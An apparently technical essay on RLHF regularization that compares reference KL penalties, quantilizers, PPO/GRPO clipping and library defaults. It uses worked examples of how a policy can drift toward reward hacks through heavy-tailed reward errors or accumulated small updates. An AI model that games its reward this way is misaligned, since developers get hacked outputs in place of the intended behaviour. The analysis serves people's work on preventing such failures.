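Jessica Taylor built a method around a limit on probability ratios. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her proposal, introduces it with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and samples at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=0.1$, it picks a random action from the best tenth.

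A quantilizer never multiplies an action's probability by more than $1/q$, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is $\ln(1/q)$. The table compares a quantilizer with a general KL limit of the same size, for an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution.

| KL divergence | Bound under a KL limit | Bound for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat ($q\approx 0.37$) | 0.12 | 0.0000027 |
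| 2.3 nats ($q=0.1$) | 0.22 | 0.00001 |
| 10 nats ($q\approx 0.000045$) | 0.77 | 0.022 |

A policy can make one rare response far more likely and still have a modest KL divergence. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each response can become than under the base distribution. With $q=0.1$, it causes at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution, however bad the worst outcome is. But its average utility can't exceed that of the best tenth of the base distribution's actions, and implementing a small $q$ by sampling takes many samples. Matching a KL divergence of 10 nats would take roughly 22,000 per decision.

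### Catastrophic Goodhart

KL divergence can stay small despite large probability ratios, which matters most when a few responses have enormous reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. Their results depend on how quickly very large values become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, such as $e^{-t}$ or $e^{-t/100}$. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

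- **Heavy-tailed error, light-tailed utility:** some policies have a proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, while their average utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.
- **Light-tailed error and utility, independent of each other:** if utility has no upper limit, the optimal penalized policy's average utility grows without limit as $\beta$ falls toward zero.

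Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic Goodhart. A policy that gives rewards above some threshold $t$ a total probability of $10/t$, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions, raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for two tails.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL with a heavy tail, $1/t^3$ | KL with a light tail, $e^{-t}$ |
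|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, exploiting more extreme rewards incurs a smaller KL penalty, because the policy needs them less often and they are not much harder to find. At the last threshold, the policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one response in 100,000, so its average utility hardly changes. With the light tail, exploiting more extreme rewards doesn't reduce the penalty.

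The formula for the optimal policy also explains the difference. With a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no optimal policy and the penalized objective can rise without limit. If utility $V$ and error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, the weight $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so the policy shifts toward high utility just as it would without the error. If both are standard normal, the optimal policy gains $1/\beta$ in utility at a KL divergence of $1/\beta^2$, half of which comes from shifting toward higher error.

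### How far the theorem applies

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, possibly along with utility. They worry more about a fixed KL cap. A policy at the cap can raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can make room for them under the cap by giving up gains in ordinary quality.

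A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still relevant if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

The reassuring result requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. They show that without it, the result can fail even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. In their example, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with utility between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility back to zero.

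To see which case applies to real reward models, they tested two open ones, Starling 7B-alpha and a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the study also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.019. This is evidence against extreme exploits of Starling at low KL divergence, though the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences and tested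 the reward rather than the error itself.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depended on utility, but they also consider the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

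Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A pass-or-fail verifiable reward is already bounded, but a policy can still exploit it. Bounding can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its developers clipped the reward, the agent would have no incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

Another remedy is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

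$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big].$$

Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. As $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and a quantilizer limits that ratio. If the order-2 divergence is at most $d$ nats, an event with probability $p$ under the reference policy can have probability at most $\sqrt{p\,e^{d}}$ under the new policy. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 0.0016 at 1 nat and 0.15 at 10 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a class of heavy tails that includes $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ but not power laws such as the $1/t^3$ in the table.

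### The reference policy must be acceptable

All these limits are relative to the reference policy, so a policy with zero divergence behaves exactly as well or as badly as the reference. If the reference policy does something unacceptable in one response out of a hundred, a policy that does it every time can have a KL divergence from the reference of just 4.6 nats ($\ln 100$). The safety case for a reference penalty therefore requires the reference policy to be acceptable, even in its rarer responses. The InstructGPT developers described the raw GPT-3 models as having "poorly characterized behavior", and they used as their reference a version first trained on human demonstrations.

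Learning from trustworthy people does not fully meet this condition. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, which is excellent imitation by the usual measure. If this model is the reference, a policy identical to it has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

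"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that a KL penalty may not prevent reward maximization even when the reference policy is an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen. In a situation without precedent, such an imitator can't rule out simple behaviours, even ones that the people it imitates would never choose. Maximizing reward is often simple to describe, so the imitator gives it some probability, and an RL policy can then adopt it with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because new kinds of situations keep arising.

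Real language models only approximate this imitator. When Cohen and colleagues trained one with RL, they found evidence of a milder version of the problem. They propose replacing the reference with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version requires too much computation, and they could not test the proposal.

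## Can many small updates carry a policy far from its starting point?

Yes, and the formula for the optimal penalized policy shows how far. Keep the same penalty, but compare each new policy with the previous one instead of with the fixed reference. In round $k$, training then looks for

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}).$$

Only the comparison policy has changed, so the solution has the same form as before: $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{k-1}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The previous policy was itself proportional to $\pi_{k-2}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and so on back to the starting policy $\pi_0$. After $n$ rounds with the same reward, the exponentials multiply:

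$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/n)}.$$

This is the optimum of a fixed penalty toward $\pi_0$ with coefficient $\beta/n$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this result for reference resets, where the comparison policy changes only after many gradient steps. The algebra is the same if it changes with every batch. After ten rounds, the penalty toward the starting policy is a tenth of its original strength, and after a thousand rounds it is almost zero.

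### A worked example

Suppose the starting policy produces a reward hack with probability 0.001. The proxy reward is 1 for the hack and 0 for every other response, and $\beta=1$. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy gives the hack a probability of 0.0027, and further training doesn't change the policy once it reaches that optimum. If the comparison policy is instead refreshed every round, each round multiplies the odds of the hack by $e$.

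| Round | Probability of the hack | KL from the previous policy | KL from the starting policy | Equivalent fixed $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 6.4 | 0.1 |

No round moves the policy by more than 0.13 nats, and the divergences of all ten rounds add up to only 0.48 nats, yet the final policy is 6.4 nats from the starting one. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can be larger between two endpoints than the sum of the steps between them. In round 7, the comparison policy already produces the hack 29% of the time, so raising the rate to 52% is a small change relative to that policy, even though the starting policy almost never produced the hack.

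Smaller steps widen the gap. With $\beta=10$, a hundred rounds lead to exactly the same final policy, but the divergences between successive policies add up to only about 0.05 nats. A developer who logs the KL divergence of each update therefore can't find the distance from the starting model by summing the logged values, and needs a frozen copy of that model to measure it.

Hard limits and clipping allow the same drift. If each update used all of the 0.01 nats that TRPO allowed in its robot experiments, the hack's probability would rise from 0.001 to more than one half in 11 updates. For PPO, suppose that a single token determines whether a response becomes the hack, and that each round raises that token's probability by 20%, the point at which clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. The probability then passes one half in 35 rounds. With an upper limit of 1.28, as in GLM-5's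 training on math problems, it takes 26 rounds, and training runs often last for thousands.

These calculations assume that the hack always gets credit for its reward. But a real policy must generate the hack before training can reinforce it, and if the hack has probability 0.001, a batch with 64 responses per prompt has only a 6% chance of including it. When it does appear and the other 63 responses score 0, it gets an advantage of 0.98, nearly the largest possible. Rarity therefore delays the rise in the hack's probability, perhaps for a long time, but doesn't limit how high that probability can go.

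### Changing the optimum and changing the path

*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) separates these two uses of a penalty for RL in general. A fixed penalty changes the problem, so its optimal policy differs from the one that maximizes reward alone. The paper then replaces the fixed penalty with a divergence from the previous policy. The stated aim is to find the original, unpenalized optimum through a series of penalized steps. In the example, that optimum is to produce the hack every time. The refreshed penalty affects how quickly the policy gets there, while the fixed penalty lowers the optimal probability of the hack to 0.0027.

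The refreshed version is a form of mirror descent, an optimization method that Nemirovsky and Yudin introduced in 1983. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) writes the update as reward minus $1/\eta$ times the divergence from the previous iterate, and recovers several RL algorithms from it. Here $\eta$ is the step size, so the coefficient on a penalty toward the previous policy is the inverse of the step size, and a developer can reasonably choose it for speed and stability. The coefficient on a reference penalty sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence, so changing it changes which policy is optimal.

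An algorithm can use both. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses updates that combine a fixed regularizer in the objective with a divergence from the previous policy. For the hack, let $x_k$ be the increase in its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, since the start of training. With a reference penalty of strength $\beta$ and a step size of $\eta$, solving each round exactly gives

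$$x_{k+1}=\frac{x_k+\eta\,r}{1+\eta\,\beta}.$$

Setting $x_{k+1}=x_k$ gives $x=r/\beta$, which does not depend on the step size $\eta$. With $r=\beta=1$, ten rounds move $x$ 99.9% of the way to this value at $\eta=1$ and 61% of the way at $\eta=0.1$. Both runs eventually converge to the same hack probability, 0.0027. If $\beta=0$, the formula becomes $x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta\,r$, and $x$ grows without limit at every step size.

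*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the pull of a KL penalty in a simplified setting where the policy chooses among good and bad answers. A penalty toward a fixed reference changes the log-odds $\ell$ of a bad answer at the rate $-\beta(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})$. This pull grows in proportion to the distance from the reference, so it eventually balances a steady push from the reward. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the pull to zero.

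### Random errors and systematic errors

A penalty toward the previous policy does protect against one kind of error in the reward, the random error in each batch's estimate. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) shows that this kind of KL regularization implicitly averages the value estimates from successive iterations. The formula for $\pi_n$ gives a simple version of this result. If the estimated reward in round $k$ is $r_k$, the exponent is the sum of the estimates divided by $\beta$, or $n$ times their average divided by $\beta$. An unlucky batch therefore has a limited effect on the policy, which later batches can correct.

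Averaging removes errors that differ from round to round, but it preserves an error that appears in every round, such as a reward model giving too much credit for length. Suppose each estimate of a response's reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant error of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the random errors typically add up to about 10, and so does the constant error. After 10,000 rounds, the random errors add up to about 100 and the constant error to 1,000. Small updates make the policy more likely to end up doing what the proxy reward actually favours, including its consistent mistakes.

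### Early stopping as an implicit penalty

Since the effective coefficient is $\beta/n$, a developer can limit drift by limiting $n$. In the example, stopping after five rounds leaves the hack at 0.13, the same value a fixed penalty of 0.2 would give. This helps explain how a run with no reference penalty can end with a policy still fairly close to the starting model. It is also consistent with what Gao and colleagues found in their experiments, where a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

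The length of the run is therefore a safety setting, even if no one treats it as one. Training for twice as long halves the implicit KL coefficient, even with the RL algorithm's settings unchanged. Meanwhile, the average proxy reward climbs from 0.13 to 0.96 between rounds 5 and 10, which looks like a reason to continue.

Shrinking the steps over time can limit how far the policy moves, just as stopping the run does. If the coefficient varies between rounds, the exponent becomes $r$ times the sum of $1/\beta_k$. When $\beta_k$ starts at 1 and doubles every round, that sum never exceeds 2, so even an endless run can't go beyond the optimum of a fixed penalty with a coefficient of 0.5. A learning rate that decays toward zero works roughly this way. PPO's usual settings don't, because the clipping interval typically stays the same width throughout a run, and the adaptive penalty targets the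 same divergence in every round.

Early stopping is exactly equivalent to a fixed penalty only when every round reaches its optimum. A neural network learns some behaviours faster than others, so if training stops early, it has probably learned the easiest ones most fully. Early stopping is therefore a poor way to filter out hacks such as padding, which are easy to learn.

### A fixed penalty does not make a large update safe

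The reference penalty can't replace the trust region either. KL divergence is at its minimum when the two policies are equal, so its gradient there is zero. The current policy equals the reference policy at the start of training, so the penalty contributes nothing to the expected first gradient step, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the learning rate is far too high, that step can ruin the policy before the penalty has any effect.

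A penalty also fails to correct the predictions that guide an update. In the earlier example of a response with two places for a worked example, the surrogate objective overestimated the reward of large changes. Adding a reference penalty with $\beta=0.05$ gives these scores:

| Probability at each place | KL from the reference | Predicted reward minus penalty | Actual reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
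| 0.10 (reference and rollout policy) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 3.52 | 1.28 | 0.00 |

The penalized surrogate still favours 0.90, where the policy does worse than if it had not trained. Only a $\beta$ above 0.36 would make this jump look worse than staying put. At that strength, the penalty also outweighs the gain from moving to 0.50, even though that move actually raises the reward from 0.18 to 0.50. A developer who uses the reference penalty alone to stabilize updates may therefore have to give up improvements that a series of small steps would have reached safely.

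Later in training, two policies can both be close to the reference and far from each other. If the reference policy chooses evenly between two responses, a policy that picks the first 95% of the time and one that picks the second 95% of the time each have a KL divergence of 0.49 nats from it. The divergence between the two is 2.65 nats, and a batch sampled from one contains few examples of the response the other usually picks.

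### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against worrying about drift. It argues that on-policy RL, which trains on responses the current policy has just generated, tends toward solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. If so, the drift in the worked example may be possible but unusual.

The researchers compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They started from a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained dozens of versions with different settings on math, science questions and tool use. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks to measure how much earlier ability they had lost. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models had lost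 very little, much less than the models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

To find out why, the researchers built a task small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained a simple network to label images of clothing and handwritten digits. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and many different policies were perfectly accurate. They then trained the network further on only the digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing. Under both training methods, a quadratic function of the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), compared with 71% in the language model experiments.

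Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the researchers calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network and used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than with RL. In the second, they compared four algorithms on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own responses kept it closer to the starting model than the other two did, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

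Shenfeld and colleagues prove a matching theorem for pass-or-fail rewards. Under idealized conditions, which neural networks don't strictly meet, policy gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always pass. This policy keeps only the responses that pass, in their original proportions. If the starting policy passes with probability $p$, the final policy is $-\ln p$ nats away from it.

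The formula for $\pi_n$ has the same limit. As $n$ grows, $e^{nr/\beta}$ increasingly favours passing responses without changing their relative proportions. The theorem therefore describes where accumulated drift ends, which may be far from the starting policy. In the worked example, only the hack earns any reward, so the closest policy that maximizes reward always hacks, and its divergence from the starting policy is 6.9 nats.

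Suppose instead that an honest solution and a hack both pass. On an easy prompt, the starting policy might solve the problem honestly with probability 0.01 and hack it with probability 0.001. Training then converges to a policy that hacks in 9% of its responses. On a harder prompt, where the honest solution has a probability of only 0.0001 and the hack still has 0.001, it converges to one that hacks 91% of the time. A policy that always solves the harder prompt honestly is 9.2 nats from the starting policy, while the mostly hacking one is 6.8 nats away. Here the bias toward nearby solutions favours the hack. A fixed reference penalty has the same bias between equally rewarded responses, though it also limits how much their combined probability can grow.

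Graded rewards weaken the protection further, because nearness to the starting policy only settles the outcome between responses with equal scores. On the easy prompt, the hack starts out ten times rarer than the honest solution. If the honest solution scores 1.0 and the hack 1.1, with $\beta=1$, the hack becomes equally common after about 23 rounds and roughly 2,200 times as common after 100.

The experiments measured forgetting rather than reward hacking. For math and science, the reward checked the final answer against a known one, which leaves less room for exploits than a learned reward model. Each RL run on a language model made only one pass through its training data, so early stopping may have contributed to the small divergences. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they didn't test the largest models, or RL that trains on responses from other policies, as asynchronous systems partly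 do.

In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, on-policy training with a more exploitable reward did not protect the policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems with no KL penalty, taking one gradient step per batch of fresh responses. The reward came from another language model of the same size, which judged whether each answer was correct. Training reduced the model's real accuracy on test problems from 37.5% to 1.9%.

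## How did the two constraints come to be confused?

In the first batch of a run, the rollout policy and the reference policy are usually the same model, so both constraints measure distance from that model. From the second batch on, they measure distance from different models. This difference is hard to see in the formulas, option names and training logs where many people encounter the constraints, because the two have shared an algorithm, a symbol and much of their vocabulary since 2019.

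### Two controllers with nearly the same design

The researchers behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained their policies with PPO and subtracted the reference penalty from the reward, so their runs had both constraints. They noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ to reach it:

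$$e_t=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the policy is at 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. Doubling $\beta$ therefore takes at least 35 steps.

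PPO's adaptive penalty had used almost the same mechanism two years earlier, and Lambert presents it as an older version of the same idea in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. But the two controllers measure divergence from different policies.

| | PPO's adaptive penalty (2017) | Reference-penalty controller (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| KL measured from | the rollout policy | the starting model |
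| Example target | 0.01 nats | 10 nats |
| Change in $\beta$ | doubles or halves | at most 2% per step |
| Policy has stopped moving, 15 nats from the start | measured KL is 0, so $\beta$ keeps halving | measured KL is 15, so $\beta$ keeps rising |

As the last row shows, PPO's controller lowers $\beta$ when the policy stops moving, wherever it has stopped, while the 2019 controller keeps pulling the policy back. Lambert notes that developers have since mostly returned to a small fixed $\beta$, or to none.

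### GRPO puts both terms in one objective

In RLHF with PPO, as Rane and colleagues describe, the last token of a response receives the reward model's score and every token receives its own share of the reference penalty. PPO then computes advantages from these combined rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, calculates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. It also moves the penalty out of the reward and into the objective:

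$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The 2017 PPO paper proposed clipping and a KL penalty as alternative ways to keep updates small. In GRPO's objective, the KL term compares the policy with the reference, and only the ratio $\rho_t$ involves the rollout policy. The objective still looks like a combination of PPO's two methods because it has both clipping and a KL term.

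When the penalty is part of the reward, clipping a token removes the penalty's contribution to the gradient along with the rest of the advantage. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss, so it still acts on clipped tokens.

The KL penalty per nat, measured against the original reward, also varies between prompts, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a prompt and each one passes or fails a test. If eight pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the penalty for each nat of divergence is $0.5\beta$ in units of the original reward. If only one passes, the penalty is $0.24\beta$. It is therefore about half as strong on prompts where success is rare, including those where the only success is a hack.

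A less visible change concerns the direction of the KL divergence. GRPO estimates the divergence at each token as $q-\ln q-1$, where $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The average of this estimate is the reverse KL, as intended. But its gradient is $(1-q)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, and averaging that over tokens from the current policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-q)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta=\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

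This is the gradient of the forward KL. Suppose a hack has a starting probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, and a single token determines whether the response becomes the hack. With $\beta=0.2$ and unscaled rewards, the hack's probability settles at 0.13 under a reverse KL penalty but at 0.80 under this estimator. With $\beta=0.1$, the hack becomes common in both cases, at 0.96 under the reverse KL penalty and 0.90 under this estimator.

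Even technical papers disagree about where GRPO's penalty goes. A footnote in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) places it in the reward.

### Option names and defaults

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, gives GRPO's objective correctly, with the old policy in the clipped ratio and the reference policy in the KL term. But it then says that clipping ensures "updates do not deviate excessively from the reference policy". An earlier version of the *TRL documentation* contains the same sentence.

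TRL's defaults make this mistake more serious. By default, TRL makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and $\beta$ is 0. A user who relies on that sentence and keeps the defaults therefore trains with neither constraint. TRL also logs the KL divergence from the reference only if $\beta$ is nonzero, so the user can't see from the log how far the policy has drifted. A developer can still measure the divergence without penalizing it. Lambert shows the logged divergence over about a million episodes of a GRPO run with $\beta=0$. The reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

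Other libraries use names that leave the comparison policy unstated. verl's *Config Explanation* lists `clip_ratio`, `use_kl_loss`, `kl_loss_coef` and `ppo_epochs` in the same block of settings, and its comments on the KL options mention only GRPO. Huawei Cloud explains in its guide to these options that `use_kl_loss` moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. This explanation does not identify the comparison policy. Unsloth does state that a higher `beta` keeps the policy closer to the reference, and describes a value of 0 as "lower memory, faster" because the software then doesn't load a reference model.

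EasyDeL, another training library, has a switch called `sync_ref_model` that updates the reference from the current policy, by default every 64 steps. When a user turns it on, the option names and the value of $\beta$ stay the same, but the reference is no longer fixed.

Developers can set the two constraints independently, whatever their names suggest. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the published settings for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as $\beta=0.001$ and $\epsilon=10$. At that $\epsilon$, clipping never affects a falling probability and affects a rising one only after it has grown elevenfold. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for an unusually long time, describes a run with both constraints. Together with GLM-5 and TRL's defaults, these two examples cover all four combinations.

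| Configuration | Limit on each update | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TRL's GRPO defaults | clipping has no effect | none |
| GLM-5, math and code | clip from 0.8 to 1.28, plus IcePop | none |
| DeepSeek-R1, as listed by TRL | almost none | $\beta=0.001$ |
| *Scaling Up RL* | clip from 0.8 to 1.4 | $\beta=0.0001$, with resets |

### One phrase for two regions

Both constraints can reasonably be called a "trust region". *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the reference penalty is the penalized (Lagrangian) form of a trust-region problem around the reference model. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) also derives the solution to a "trust-region problem", with the same objective and the same exponential formula, but its KL term measures divergence from the current policy rather than the reference model,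 so the derivations differ only in the subscript on one policy.

Textbooks repeat the ambiguity. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) calls the KL term "the trust region of RLHF" and correctly explains that it stops the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The next section introduces PPO's ratio to the old policy, and the accompanying code logs `approx_kl`, calculated from the old and new policies. A later table recommends monitoring KL from the reference to detect reward hacking. A student who watches `approx_kl` for that purpose could see values near zero throughout a run, even as the policy drifts far from the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reference term as both a trust-region penalty and a way to keep the policy in the region where the reward model was trained.

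In *KL divergence or trust region?*, a thread on a DeepLearning.AI course forum, a learner had understood from a video that the trust region keeps the model close to the initial model, and then read that the KL penalty does this. The learner asked which was right, and later whether the two were doing the same thing. A reply said that the trust region limits movements in "the PPO policy itself not the LLM", although in this setting the policy is the language model. Nobody in the thread mentioned the rollout policy, which would have answered the question.

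Some sources do keep the two constraints separate. Rane and colleagues distinguish the penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model from TRPO's limit on each update, and they distinguish both from PPO's clipping. Lambert treats drift from the sampler and drift from the initial model as different things, though one of his slides groups the trust region with the KL penalty in its title, "The trust region / KL pen. is moving on".

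He et al. also distinguish the two constraints clearly: a reference penalty limits reward hacking, and clipping keeps training stable. But they then call the region each constraint allows a trust region, and argue that forcing the policy to stay where the two overlap excludes good policies as training moves it away from the starting model. They merge the constraints into one penalty that pulls the policy toward a mixture of the two comparison policies, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_t$ the latest policy. On a helpfulness task, another language model judged the outputs of two PPO variants with both KL penalties better than those of standard PPO about 59% and 60% of the time.

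The merged penalty is also a weaker reference penalty. If every round reaches its optimum, the increase $x_t$ in a hack's log-odds follows

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,x_t+\frac{r}{\beta},$$

which settles at $r/(\alpha\beta)$. In the long run this is equivalent to a fixed penalty with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. For the hack that starts at 0.001, with $r=\beta=1$, the final probability is 0.0027 at $\alpha=1$, 0.0073 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.96 at $\alpha=0.1$. Increasing the weight on stability therefore reduces protection against hacking unless the developer raises $\beta$ to compensate. He and colleagues do report higher reward at the same KL divergence, so a looser penalty may not explain all of the improvement, but that reward is still a proxy.

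### From small updates to unsurprising behaviour

The confusion also affects arguments about safety. One such argument is meant to explain why language models seem to find bizarre ways to score points less often than the game-playing agents of the 2010s did. The proposed reason is that RL researchers have increasingly limited how far each update changes a policy's probabilities. If training makes only small changes to what a model already does, a model asked to get someone out of a burning building should not blow the building up unless similar strategies have worked for it before. On this view, researchers pursuing better performance have also made models safer. Careful proponents claim only that extreme solutions become less likely, and accept that a small change in the probabilities of actions can still cause a large change in outcomes.

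The argument is right about individual updates, but small changes can add up to a large one over training, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. The exception for strategies that "have worked before" includes everything the model has tried during training. Once a slightly unusual strategy has earned a reward, it becomes more common, and a more unusual one is then only a small change away.

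The history doesn't fit well either. Researchers developed TRPO and PPO on simulated robots and games in the 2010s, so small updates were already common when agents were finding bizarre exploits. The starting point is a better candidate for what changed. Language models begin RL after learning from human text, and a reference penalty, if there is one, keeps them close to where they began. This would support a different argument, that protection depends on the fixed reference and weakens if developers remove it.

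Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Bista's derivation shows that it starts from the optimal penalized policy and compares the model with a fixed reference throughout, although it can be mistaken for another method for keeping updates small.

Small steps can still affect where training ends up. Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with a fixed reference whose coefficient shrank to $\beta/i$ in iteration $i$. The two methods have the same optimum if every iteration converges, but resets performed better. The researchers think this is because a reset keeps the policy near the good region that the previous iteration found. This supports the idea that comparing the policy with a nearby reference helps learning, though resets still don't limit total drift.

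### Wording and plans

Even a fixed reference penalty may restrain how a model writes more than what it decides to do. A policy can produce fluent, natural paragraphs that lead to a reward hack. Suppose a response consists of a decision $d$ and the text $w$ that carries it out. The KL divergence then splits exactly:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(d)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(d)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(w\mid d)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid d)\big)\Big].$$

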